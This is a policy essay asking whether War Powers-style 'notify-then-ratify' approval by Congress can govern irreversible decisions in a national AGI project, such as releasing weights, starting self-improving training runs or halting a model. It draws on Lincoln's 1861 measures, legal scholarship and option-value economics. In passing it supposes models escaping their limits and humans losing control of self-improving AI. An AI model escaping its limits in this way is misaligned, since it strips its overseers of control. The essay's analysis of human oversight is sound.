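# Irreversible AI decisions and the limits of after-the-fact approval by Congress

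## The sixty-day clock and the decisions a national AGI project would face

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 governs the use of United States troops without a declaration of war. Broadly, a president who sends forces into fighting must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after sixty days unless Congress has approved. In practice this lets a president act first and seek consent afterwards, which makes the statute a natural model for other emergencies that may move faster than a legislature.

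Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, could create such emergencies. A commission that advises Congress has urged the US government to fund a crash programme to build it. Officials running such a project would sometimes face a choice that they believed could not wait for a vote. A late vote may be good enough if Congress can still undo the choice some weeks later, but otherwise it will settle little except who takes the blame.

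### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress enacted the *War Powers Resolution* on 7 November 1973 over President Nixon's veto. *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), by Congress's research staff, the Congressional Research Service, reports that concern about presidents using force without Congress's consent had grown in the wake of the Vietnam War. The Resolution begins with a narrow account of presidential power, under which a president may introduce forces into hostilities, or into situations where hostilities are clearly imminent, only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in a national emergency created by an attack on the United States, its territories or its armed forces.

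The President must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces in, and must keep consulting until the forces are out. Congress did not specify which members the President must consult, and it set no penalty for failing to consult.

Within 48 hours of introducing forces, the President must send a written report to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who presides when the Vice President is away. The report must explain the circumstances that made the deployment necessary, the legal authority for it, and its expected scope and duration. Combat-equipped deployments into foreign territory and large reinforcements of troops already abroad also require a report. But the sixty-day limit applies only to actual or imminent hostilities, and Congress did not define "hostilities". The Congressional Research Service notes that the House report on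 the original bill took the term to include a confrontation in which nobody has fired yet but there is a clear and present danger of armed conflict. A president who can maintain that an operation falls short of hostilities avoids the deadline.

The President must end the use of force after sixty calendar days unless Congress has declared war, passed a specific authorisation or extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The sixty days run from the day the President submits the report or the day it is due, whichever comes first, so withholding the report does not stop the clock. A president who wants to continue needs majorities in both houses, because the operation must end if Congress does nothing.

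The President can add up to thirty days, but only to withdraw the troops. He must certify in writing that "unavoidable military necessity" concerning their safety requires their continued use during a prompt removal. On paper, an operation that Congress never approves can last at most about 92 days: two before the report, sixty on the clock and thirty for withdrawal.

Lawyers disagree about whether the sixty days give the President any power. Some think he may fight for any reason for that long. The Congressional Research Service observes that this might seem to conflict with the narrow account of his war powers at the start of the statute, and with section 8(d), under which the statute gives him no authority he would otherwise lack. It reads the sixty days mainly as time for Congress to authorise military action it has not yet authorised.

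Congress also set itself a timetable for using that window. A bill to authorise the operation gets priority if a member introduces it by day 30. The foreign affairs committee of the member's house must report a bill by day 36, and that house must vote within three days. The other house's committee must report by day 46, and that house must also vote within three days. If the two versions differ, a conference committee must file a compromise by day 56, which leaves both houses four days to finish. Either house can vote to depart from most of these deadlines. The priority rules also don't guarantee a vote on the bill itself. The Congressional Research Service's guide *War Powers Resolution* (2025) describes them as a chance to obtain a vote on such legislation or, "more often", a vote in relation to it.

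Section 5(c) gave Congress a way to stop an operation before day 60. If Congress has not authorised hostilities abroad, it may at any time pass a concurrent resolution directing the President to remove the forces. Both houses must pass a concurrent resolution, but it does not go to the President, so the President cannot veto it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can take legislative action only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President. The ruling did not strike down section 5(c), but it called the section into question.

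Congress then enacted a substitute in a State Department authorisation act. It gives priority in the Senate, but not in the House, to a joint resolution ordering the forces out. A joint resolution goes to the President, and Congress needs two thirds of each house to override a veto. The first resolution to pass the full Senate by this route did so on 13 December 2018 and concerned US involvement in Yemen's war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019).

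A similar law for AI that let Congress cancel an executive decision by concurrent resolution would be open to the same objection as section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution. A rule that the decision lapses unless Congress approves it by ordinary legislation avoids that objection, because the approval passes both houses and goes to the President like any other bill. The sixty-day limit is therefore the part of the Resolution most worth copying, if any part is.

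### The assumption that troops can come home

Under the resolution, forces must withdraw if Congress declines to authorise the operation or votes to end it. The resolution allows thirty extra days because withdrawal takes time and can be dangerous. These remedies presuppose that there is still something to call off on day 60, and that calling it off recovers most of what Congress cared about.

Congress can only partly reverse a war by refusing to approve it. Its vote cannot bring back the dead, and withdrawing American forces will not return an enemy that has retaliated or drawn in its allies to its position in the first week. Other governments will also draw conclusions from the withdrawal that no later resolution can erase. Members may hesitate to refuse approval while troops are under fire, so the military action itself could make approval more likely. A bombing raid that begins and ends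 in one night is over before the 48-hour report is due, so the sixty-day limit has no effect on it.

For after-the-fact approval to work, an act need not be fully reversible, but it must go on long enough that stopping it midway would spare the country a large part of the harm. A long ground deployment usually meets this condition, but a single air strike does not. Any decision about AI can be judged the same way, by how much of the harm Congress could still prevent when it votes.

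From here on, an act counts as irreversible if no later decision can remove its main effects without unacceptable expense or harm. The reversal window is the time after an act during which it can still be undone. "Main" and "unacceptable" are matters of judgement, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether an expensive retreat counts as undoing an act. But it is often clear whether the window is shorter than sixty days. If it closes after ten, a sixty-day deadline gives Congress no control over the act.

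### Approval after, before and in advance

Under notify-then-ratify, the executive acts, promptly tells the legislature, and must win its approval within a fixed time. The sixty-day clock is the standard American example. The legislature's approval, called ratification, makes lawful what the executive has already done.

Under prior approval, the act is unlawful until the legislature, or a body it has empowered, has approved it. Under advance authorisation, the legislature approves a class of acts before any emergency arises, with conditions attached, and the executive may act at once when those conditions hold. This combines speed with consent, but it requires legislators to foresee the emergency.

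Section 8(a) of the 1973 War Powers Resolution bars a president from inferring authority for hostilities from any law, including a spending law, unless the law specifically authorises the hostilities and states that it is meant to do so. A national AI project would need a similar rule, because it would depend on annual appropriations, and government lawyers could argue that by funding a training run Congress had approved whatever the run led to.

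### Weights, hosted models and training runs

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Because weights are stored as files, a thief can copy them perfectly and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

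Most people who use a powerful model use a hosted one, which they reach only through its operator's servers, without access to the weights. The operator can restrict the model or switch it off, as in the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and people then run the model on machines the developer does not control.

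In a self-improving training run, AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of the process. This is a forecast from an executive whose company is in the AI race, and others in the field expect slower progress. But an approval rule should still account for the possibility, because the rule has to be in place before such a run begins.

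During any long training run, engineers save the model's state at intervals. They can resume the run from one of these checkpoints or roll the model back to it. Rolling back restores only the model, and does not undo any actions it took on outside systems in the meantime or delete any copies somebody made.

### What a national AGI project would be, and what exists

A national AGI project is an effort to build AGI that the government runs or directs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a prominent proposal for one in its annual report of 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first of the report's 32 recommendations was for Congress to establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest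 human minds at every task.

Despite the comparison, the Commission did not ask for a secret government laboratory. The Decoder, in *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, set out the mechanics. Congress would provide long-term contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI projects a DX rating, the mark of highest national priority in the Pentagon's system for allocating industrial resources. (The headline runs ahead of events: the Commission recommends, and Congress decides.)

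Under such a scheme, the weights would probably be stored on company machines, and company engineers would carry out the orders. The President would have to rely on contracts and whatever emergency powers he could claim, which would give him less control than he has over an army. Congress would have to create and fund the programme, so it could write approval rules into the founding statute without time pressure.

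President Trump has since announced the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, which has a smaller job than a national AGI project would. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, which an order of 29 September told executive agencies to use in official communications, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, which coordinates federal policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force will not function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express's *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

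The Force's charter points away from a government takeover. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account, relayed in Hindustan Times's *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the Force will defer to industry as the main manager of AI risk and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Its work may continue past the 120 days, or an agency may take over its functions.

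One item in the charter relates to the War Powers model. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the Force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. Companies would then have to inform the executive, but press accounts of the charter mention no duty on the executive to inform Congress of anything. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation.

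Coverage of the Force and other federal AI programmes has not revealed a government-run AGI project, though a classified one would not be expected to appear there. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it set up a shared computing platform. FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* describes how the platform joins federal datasets to the national laboratories' supercomputers, so that scientists can train models for research and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) calls it a "scientific platform" and does not mention AGI in its description.

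The Genesis Mission is also not funded like a crash programme. A year after its launch, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and Genesis was still running on the previous year's funding levels. Its director, Darío Gil, said it could not succeed at the intended scale "without Congress making it their own".

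Private companies still build the leading models. *AI #197*, a survey from early December 2026 by the newsletter writer thezvi, named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the one he mostly used. The Justice Department also assumed that private companies would keep developing AI when it created a task force against its misuse in November 2026. Attorney General Todd Blanche said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

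A national AGI project is only a proposal, and its rules are still undecided. That could change quickly in a crisis, when officials would have the least time to work out which of their decisions Congress could later reverse.

### Eight decisions

Officials who ran such a project could find themselves making any of these decisions in a hurry.

1. Opening a hosted model to users. The project lets people outside it use a model through its servers, perhaps because the model can help hospitals in an epidemic or defenders in a wave of cyberattacks.
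2. Releasing weights. It publishes a model for anyone to download, for example so that defenders everywhere can run it without waiting for access.
3. Starting a self-improving run. The likely pressure is a report that a rival country has started one, or is about to.
4. Ordering a halt. Officials stop a training run or shut down a model already in use, after signs that it has escaped its limits. If the alarm proves false, they may have given up part of a lead.
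5. Sharing weights with an ally. The government gives another government its own copy, which the ally can then run, study or lose to spies.
6. Deleting weights. Officials destroy every copy they hold, because they fear an imminent theft or have concluded that the model is too dangerous to keep.
7. Seizing a private laboratory. The government takes control of a company's computers, models and perhaps its staff. This already has advocates: Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction should not stay in the hands of a few very rich men.
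8. Attacking a rival's computers. The United States sabotages or bombs a foreign data centre to slow a competing project. If the armed forces did this and the operation counted as hostilities, the War Powers Resolution would apply as it stands, with its 48 hours and its sixty days.

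## The case for acting first and asking Congress afterwards

An official facing one of these eight decisions may have only hours to make it, and may know things that most of Congress does not. A president can give an order in minutes, while Congress has to assemble, learn the facts and pass the same text through both houses. An adversary may also learn from an open debate what is coming. Legislators cannot foresee every emergency when they write a statute, either. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whom many of the American founders had read, concluded that rulers need a "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without the backing of a law and sometimes against the law.

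Supporters also argue that much of the benefit of a later vote would come from its effect on officials before they act. An official who must explain herself to Congress within days, and whose act becomes unlawful if the vote goes against her, has reason to do no more than the danger requires.

The most famous American test of this idea came in 1861, when a president went to war eighty days before Congress met.

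### Lincoln in the spring of 1861

Fort Sumter, a federal fort in Charleston harbour, fell to Confederate forces on 13 April 1861, about six weeks after Abraham Lincoln took office. Two days later he called out 75,000 militia and summoned Congress to meet on 4 July, and until then he acted on his own authority.

The American Annual Cyclopaedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* reprints a Senate resolution that listed Lincoln's measures with their dates. After the militia call, he proclaimed a blockade of the ports of seven seceding states on 19 April and extended it to Virginia and North Carolina on 27 April. Also on 27 April, he authorised the army's commanding general to suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review his detention, near any military line between Philadelphia and Washington. On 3 May he called for 42,034 volunteers and added 22,714 men to the regular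 army and 18,000 to the navy. On 10 May he also let the commander on the Florida coast suspend habeas corpus.

When Congress met, Lincoln defended these measures on different grounds in his *July 4th Message to Congress*. He believed the militia call and the blockade were "strictly legal". He was less sure about the volunteers and the larger army and navy, but had gone ahead with them, "whether strictly legal or not", because the public seemed to demand them and he trusted Congress to ratify them. He also believed he had done nothing beyond Congress's constitutional power, so he was claiming a right to do early what Congress could have ordered.

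Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus on different grounds again. That May, Chief Justice Roger Taney had ruled in *Ex parte Merryman* that only Congress could suspend the writ, and Lincoln had not complied. Lincoln asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted, and the government go to pieces, "lest that one be violated". Admirers of strong presidents like to quote this question, but he went on to deny that he had violated any law. The Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion when public safety requires it and does not name the branch that decides. Lincoln argued that its framers could not have meant every danger to run its course until Congress met, since rebels might prevent it from meeting. He left any legislation on the subject to Congress's "better judgment".

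Some senators would have approved everything. Baker of Oregon promised to "ratify whatever needs ratification". Others went through the measures one at a time. Kennedy of Maryland said that nobody had told him why the army had suspended habeas corpus in his state, where the civil authorities were in control. Polk of Missouri complained that John Merryman, the prisoner in Taney's case, was, as far as he knew, still in a military fort. King of New York wanted the army cut back to its old size within six months of the war's end, and the Senate accepted a milder proviso that the resolution authorised no permanent increase. Supporters of notify-then-ratify hope for this kind of scrutiny.

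### What Congress ratified, and what it could have reversed

Congress ratified Lincoln's measures on 6 August 1861, in the third section of an act that raised privates' pay to thirteen dollars a month. The section approved all the President's acts, proclamations and orders since 4 March "respecting the army and navy" or relating to the militia and volunteers, and gave them the same force as if Congress had expressly authorised them beforehand. According to the U.S. Congress's *Public Acts of the Thirty-Seventh Congress of the United States*, the session ended that day, 113 days after Lincoln called up the militia. A sixty-day limit would have expired in June, before Congress met, so Lincoln would have had to recall Congress sooner or stop.

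The Senate resolution would have approved both suspensions of habeas corpus by name, but the act did not mention them. A marginal note beside the ratifying section cites Lincoln's Proclamations 3 to 7, the last of which suspended the writ on three Florida islands. That gave the government's lawyers a basis for arguing that the section also approved suspending habeas corpus, but its text covers only military matters.

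In early March 1863, nearly two years after the first suspension, Congress authorised the President to suspend the writ of habeas corpus, as ProQuest's *37th Congress* records. It also protected the people who had carried out the arrests. The act's liability section, which *Union Letters, Orders, Reports* reprints, made a presidential order a defence in every court against any civil suit or prosecution for a search, seizure or imprisonment.

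Meanwhile, owners of ships and cargoes that the navy had captured before Congress met were fighting in court to get them back. They lost by five votes to four in the Supreme Court's *Prize Cases* (1863). Justice Robert Grier wrote for the majority that the President had to meet the war as he found it, "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name". That reasoning decided the case, but Grier added that if Lincoln had needed Congress's sanction, the act of 6 August had cured the defect. He conceded that the objection to retroactive laws might carry some weight in a criminal trial. The majority therefore endorsed ratification only as a fallback argument, and only for property captured at sea.

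Justice Samuel Nelson, writing for the four dissenters, thought the early captures were void and that "no subsequent ratification could make them valid". He also doubted that the emergency had required Lincoln to use the powers of war without Congress. Statutes of 1795 and 1807 already let a president use the militia, army and navy against an insurrection, and Congress could assemble "within any thirty days". Lincoln had called it to meet eighty days later, so he was partly responsible for the long delay.

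Suppose that Congress had voted No on 6 August. The consequences would have differed from one measure to the next.

| Measure | In the act of 6 August 1861? | What a refusal could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Militia call, 15 April | Yes | Very little, because most of the men had served their three months and gone home |
| Blockade, 19 and 27 April | Yes, on the Supreme Court majority's reading | Reopened the ports and returned ships and cargoes, or their value; lost trade would have stayed lost |
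| Volunteers, larger army and navy, 3 May | Yes | Discharged the recruits, without recovering the money already spent |
| Suspensions of habeas corpus, 27 April and 10 May | Not mentioned | Freed the prisoners or sent them before a judge, without giving back the time they had served |

Apart from the militia call, these measures were still in effect when Congress voted, and an order could have ended any of them. Captured goods were especially easy to return. In the *Prize Cases*, the majority returned thirty casks of tobacco to a New York firm almost two years after the navy seized them in Virginia.

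Congress had less freedom to reject the war as a whole. The Union army had lost the first battle of Bull Run sixteen days before the vote, and refusing to ratify would have meant disbanding its forces in front of a victorious enemy. Lincoln's example is good evidence that a later vote can work for public measures that continue over time and can be stopped by an order. It is much weaker evidence for an act that is finished on the day it begins, such as publishing a model's weights.

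### Breaking the law openly

Lincoln came close to admitting that he had acted illegally, but never quite did. The law professor Oren Gross thinks officials who break the law in an emergency should admit it. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) proposes an "extra-legal measures" model, in which a legislature writes no emergency exceptions into its most important prohibitions. An official who believes that only a forbidden act can prevent a disaster may go ahead, but she must say publicly what she did and accept that it was illegal. The public then judges her, directly or through its representatives.

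If the public condemns the act, the official may have to resign, or face prosecution, lawsuits or impeachment. If the public approves, the legislature may pass a law protecting her from liability, or voters may re-elect the president who gave the order. Even then, the victims may receive compensation. Gross tests the model on police who torture a prisoner to find a bomb in a shopping mall. He first asks whether the torture was the practical thing to do, and then, separately, whether the community should forgive it. Since officials cannot be sure of forgiveness, he expects them to hesitate. Locke's prerogative gives them less reason to hesitate, because Locke treated the public as having consented in advance to any use of power for its good.

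Gross prefers open lawbreaking to legal exceptions because exceptions spread. In 1988 the British government limited suspects' right to silence in Northern Ireland and presented this as a measure against terrorism, although the text covered every suspect. In 1994 Parliament copied the rules almost word for word into general criminal law, and people who had not objected in 1988 found it hard to do so then.

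He finds forerunners among early American leaders. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson bought Louisiana from France although he believed that the Constitution gave the federal government no power to do so, and wrote that Congress "must ratify and pay for it". He wrote this in a private letter, so even Jefferson did not fully follow the model. In a harsher case, General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus in New Orleans in 1815 and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. Jackson paid a $1,000 fine with his own money, and Congress refunded it with interest twenty-nine years later.

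The founding statute of a national AGI project could follow Gross by, for example, forbidding the release of weights without Congress's approval, with no emergency exception. An official who released them anyway would immediately be breaking the law, whereas under notify-then-ratify she could at least claim that the first sixty days were lawful. Gross's model is therefore closer to prior approval than its name suggests, and it probably deters more than notify-then-ratify.

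But the model depends on officials saying openly what they have done, which conflicts with one of the main arguments for acting first. If they need secrecy because an open debate would warn a rival, they can hardly announce the act right afterwards. They could tell a few members of Congress in confidence, but then the public could not judge them. This was less of a problem for Lincoln, who issued most of his measures as public proclamations.

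### Politics as the restraint

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also law professors, think that statutes like the War Powers Resolution restrain presidents much less than lawyers suppose. In their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that Congress has too little information and moves too slowly to control a modern president by law, and that judges usually get involved late and defer to the president. They think presidents hold back because they need votes, allies and a public that believes them. A distrusted president can accomplish little, so he has reason to reassure people, for instance by appointing members of the other party or letting outsiders check his work.

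A later article by Posner and Vermeule opens with an imaginary paper whose author calls all officials ambitious and then asks judges to solve the problem with better doctrine, even though judges are officials too. The same objection applies to an approval statute for AI, since ambitious legislators would write it and ambitious executive branch lawyers would interpret it.

The history of war powers partly supports the case for acting first. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, a law review article, describes how Congress influences presidents mainly through persuasion and leverage, while courts usually decline to decide war powers disputes. It also argues that presidents have a reason to seek Congress's backing even without a legal duty to do so, because threats abroad are more credible when nobody can question the president's authority to carry them out.

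But the same article's account of 1950 suggests that this may be worth little once a president has acted. After North Korea invaded the South, Harry Truman ordered air and naval support for South Korea and consulted congressional leaders only the next day. His advisers considered asking for a resolution afterwards but decided against it, partly because friendly leaders in Congress feared that asking would weaken his claim to have acted on his own constitutional authority. The intervention was very popular at first, so going without a vote did Truman little immediate harm.

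The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023) is more critical of the idea that political pressure is enough to restrain presidents. It accuses presidents of both parties of declaring or using emergencies as a pretext. Donald Trump used emergency powers for his border wall after Congress gave him only part of the money, and Joe Biden used them to cancel student debt after he failed to get the policy through Congress. When the report appeared, 41 emergencies were in force under the main statute, the oldest of them 43 years old. Congress can take back the powers it has delegated only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

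Posner and Vermeule could answer that voters knew about the wall and the student loans and could punish either president for them. That is a fair answer for policies the public can see, but it works less well for a classified AI project. Voters notice when soldiers are killed, but they would not notice that officials had given an ally a copy of a model's weights, and the next election might be two years away. For such decisions, a fixed deadline has an advantage over politics alone because officials must at least put the matter to a vote or stop, though this helps only if stopping still achieves something.

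### When waiting is the irreversible act

Supporters of acting first can argue that waiting for Congress to approve an AI decision may also have irreversible effects. A country that starts a self-improving run first may pull further ahead each month, because each new model would speed up work on the next. A rival's head start of a few weeks could then grow until no other country could catch up. Congress could not undo that lead by passing a law, just as it could not recall published weights.

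Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (STL.News, 2026, citing Reuters), which is the worry behind this argument. His task force exists partly to keep the United States ahead. The remark shows what the official responsible for the policy believes, but he did not claim that a rival's lead would last, and the remark is not evidence that it would.

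The argument also depends on how much the wait for Congress adds to the risk of losing the race, since much of that risk would exist whether or not Congress voted. Suppose, purely for illustration, that waiting ten days for a vote adds one percentage point to the chance of a lasting loss. Suppose also that acting at once has a five per cent chance of being an equally bad and permanent mistake, and that Congress would catch half of such mistakes. Waiting then removes two and a half points of risk and adds one. If the ten days added four points, acting first would be better. Nobody knows the real figures, and the officials who want to act will usually supply the estimates.

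Such estimates can be badly wrong. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared a German bomb, and Allied investigators later found that Germany had not been close to building one. A mistaken report of a rival's training run could lead a president to start his own, and the rival's government might then start one in response.

The argument also supports some of the eight decisions more than others. It is strongest for starting a self-improving run and has some force for giving defenders access to a model during a cyberattack. It does little to justify publishing weights, because the rival could download them too. But it applies very well to stopping. If thieves are about to copy a model, or a model has begun to escape its limits, an hour's delay may do permanent damage, whereas engineers can often resume a halted run from a checkpoint.

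The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* (2023) urged the president to act first by declaring a national emergency and appointing government-paid directors to the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors. The directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would have "some say" in keeping projects consistent with national security. The president would pass their risk reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the executive renewed it based on the directors' concerns, and Congress could override it at any time.

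This control is modest, and most of it would be easy to reverse. The government could quickly withdraw its directors, though they would still know what they had read. But the proposal reverses the default of the War Powers Resolution, because the order would continue for a year if Congress did nothing, and the executive could renew it. Congress would in practice need two thirds of each house to end the order over a president's objection.

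The article also suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against him, and it cites Lincoln's defiance of Taney. Lincoln is an awkward precedent because he insisted that he had broken no law, invited Congress to legislate, and defied an order from a single justice. In 1866, a year after Lincoln's death, the full Court ruled against him on a related matter. The justices unanimously held that a president could not set up military tribunals for citizens where the ordinary courts were open, according to Teaching American History's *The Prize Cases*. All five members of the majority in the *Prize Cases* joined that ruling.

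### How far the threat of later judgment reaches

Ratification mainly settles who was right and who must pay. That matters a lot when payment can make up for the harm, as it could for a merchant who had lost his tobacco. When nobody can repair the harm, the later vote is useful mainly because expecting it can influence the official's decision, so the case for acting first rests heavily on deterrence.

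The threat of punishment can deter an official only so much. Her expected loss is roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, and the severity is limited to disgrace, ruin or prison. The harm from an AI decision may have no such limit. Beyond a certain point, the threat of punishment gives her no extra reason to be careful as the possible harm grows, and a bad enough outcome might leave no working legislature to hold her to account.

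Fear of punishment also deters selfish acts more than mistaken ones. An official who uses an emergency as a pretext may reconsider if she expects a hostile vote. One who sincerely believes that a rival will dominate the world by spring will accept the risk of prison, as she is practically expected to under Gross's model, even though she may be wrong. Having to defend the decision afterwards may still help by pushing her to check the evidence and keep a record, but only if she has time to check.

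The threat is weaker still if the president expects protection. Congress eventually refunded Jackson's fine, and in 1863 it protected the officers who had made arrests under Lincoln. A modern president has less to fear from prosecutors than they did. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. The decision does not protect the officials and engineers who would carry out a president's order to release a model or start a run, but the president could pardon them for any federal crime before leaving office.

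## The case for a vote before anything irreversible

If fear of a later vote restrains officials only weakly, the vote itself has to protect the country, and it can do that only while Congress can still change the outcome. When Congress votes on a military operation that is under way, it can choose to continue or end it. Once an act has destroyed what existed before, approval and disapproval lead to much the same future. A vote against the act can still shame the president, shrink his next budget or begin an impeachment, but it cannot restore what was destroyed.

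Suppose the executive publishes a model's weights and asks Congress to ratify the decision eight weeks later. By then thousands of people may have copies. Members who would have opposed publication must now ask whether condemning it would do any good. Some will vote yes because a no vote would embarrass the government abroad or expose loyal officials to lawsuits, and would not recall any copies. The tally will therefore tend to overstate how many members would have agreed beforehand, and a later president may cite the vote as a precedent.

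Many acts are less final than this. A president can leave Congress free to reverse a decision but make reversing it far harder than refusing it at the start would have been.

### A fleet and fifty destroyers

In 1907 Theodore Roosevelt decided to send sixteen battleships from the Atlantic to the Pacific. In his 1913 autobiography he recalled that the chairman of the Senate's naval affairs committee announced that the ships could not go, because Congress would refuse the money. Roosevelt replied that he already had enough money to get them to the Pacific, and that they would stay there if Congress would not pay for the journey home, so Congress paid for it.

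Popular versions turn Roosevelt's reply into a taunt. His own account is drier, but it may not be exact either, since he was telling a story about his own cleverness several years later. The dates are more certain. The fleet left Virginia on 16 December 1907, sailed round the world and returned on 22 February 1909, so Congress could reverse the decision and in effect did. Senators from the eastern seaboard, including the chairman, Eugene Hale of Maine, wanted the battleships near their own coast. Refusing money would have kept the fleet there before it sailed, but would have kept it away afterwards.

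On 2 September 1940 Franklin Roosevelt agreed to give Britain fifty old destroyers, and Britain gave the United States 99-year leases on sites for bases from Newfoundland to British Guiana. Roosevelt used an executive agreement, without a vote in Congress. That June Congress had barred the transfer of naval material unless the chief of naval operations certified that the country's defence did not need it. Attorney General Robert Jackson advised that the chief could weigh the value of the new bases against the loss of the ships, and the chief then certified the transfer. Roosevelt sent Congress the documents the next day, for its information. British crews began taking over the ships at Halifax within about a week.

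Once Britain had the destroyers, no American law could have brought them back, because Britain was at war and had no intention of returning them. Congress did get an indirect vote on the deal when the administration asked for money to build on the leased sites. Refusing would have wasted the bases without recovering any ships, so members who had opposed the deal had good reason to vote for the money.

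The deal also shows the risk of requiring prior approval. Britain was expecting an invasion, isolationists in the Senate could have talked for weeks, and few people today think Roosevelt was wrong to help. But many of the destroyers needed long repairs before the Royal Navy could use them, so a short debate might have harmed Britain less than it seemed at the time, and the main danger was a debate that went on indefinitely.

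### What an open option is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explained why losing a choice should count as a loss in itself. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can build on wild land now or later, cannot restore it afterwards, and will learn more in the meantime about what it is worth. They showed that the planner should put a lower value on building immediately, because she would lose the chance to use what she learns later. This holds even if she is not averse to risk. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached a similar result and named it the "irreversibility effect". A planner who replaces an uncertain future with her best average forecast and treats it as certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

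The effect depends on two conditions. Information has to arrive during the wait, and it has to be capable of changing the decision.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Officials want to release a model's weights. The release gains 100 if the model is safe and loses 400 if it is not, and they put the chance that it is unsafe at 15 per cent. They have these options:

- Release now. The expected value is 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 400, which is 85 − 60 = 25.
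- Wait, at a cost of 10, learn the truth, and release only if the model is safe. The expected value is 0.85 × 100 − 10 = 75.

An official who compares releasing now with never releasing sees 25 against nothing and goes ahead. She has overlooked the option worth 75.

Now suppose that the officials could recall the release if it proved unsafe, at a loss of 20 instead of 400. Releasing at once would then be worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 20 = 82, which is 7 more than waiting. The model is as likely to be unsafe as before, but the possibility of recall makes releasing at once the better choice. The War Powers Resolution likewise lets the president act first on the assumption that the action can be reversed, which is a good bet with these numbers.

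Congress would not learn the whole truth by waiting, so assume only that it never blocks a safe release and stops some share of the unsafe ones. Losses from unsafe releases average 60, and the delay for a vote adds a loss of 10, so the vote breaks even if it stops 10/60, or one in six, of the unsafe releases.

The result changes a good deal with the chance that the model is unsafe.

| Chance the model is unsafe | Release now | Wait and learn the truth | Release now, recall possible | Unsafe releases a vote must catch |
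|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25 | 75 | 82 | 1 in 6 |
| 5% | 75 | 85 | 94 | 1 in 2 |
| 1% | 95 | 89 | 98.8 | No vote is worth the delay |

With these stakes, a vote is not worth the delay if the chance of an unsafe model is below 2.5 per cent. A larger possible loss makes a vote easier to justify. If an unsafe release caused a loss of 4,000 instead of 400, then at a 15 per cent chance the vote would need to catch only one in sixty unsafe models. A vote is harder to justify if delay does more harm, and supporters of acting first will say that delay is very harmful because it can give a rival a lasting lead.

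The one-in-six figure assumes, generously, that Congress never blocks a safe release. Each safe release it blocks loses 100. If it wrongly stopped one safe release in ten, it would have to catch about three unsafe ones in ten to break even. If Congress voted by tossing a coin, the expected value would fall to 2.5, a tenth of what the officials would get by releasing the model without asking. Prior approval is therefore worthwhile only if Congress can tell safe proposals from unsafe ones noticeably better than chance.

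The delay before a vote must also produce new information. Tests, hearings and outside experts can provide it, but a debate that only repeats existing beliefs delays the decision without teaching anyone anything. Some facts about a model emerge only when people use it. In those cases, officials may learn more by giving a few users access on government-controlled servers than by withholding the model.

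### Nuclear weapons and consent beforehand

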